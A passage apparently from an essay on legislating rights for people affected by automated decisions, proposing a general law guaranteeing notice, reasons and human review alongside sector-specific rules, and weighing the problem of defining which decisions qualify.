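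A legislature could use the same structure in binding form. The general law would guarantee notice, a specific reason and access to a person who can change the decision in every sector. Rules for each sector would set the deadlines, list the evidence that counts, and determine whether the decision takes effect during the review. They could add to the general rights but not remove them. A Korean borrower would then have both the new calculation and the right to refuse. The scholarship applicant would have some protection even before anyone wrote a rule for scholarships.

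The drawback is that the general law would have to define which decisions are important enough, and legislators have struggled with that wherever they have tried. A broad definition would bring in thousands of minor decisions, and organisations would ask for exceptions, as they did in Colorado. But a missing sector rule does more harm than an unnecessary notice, because a person can ignore the notice, while an applicant in a sector without rules may have nobody to send the correct attendance figure to.
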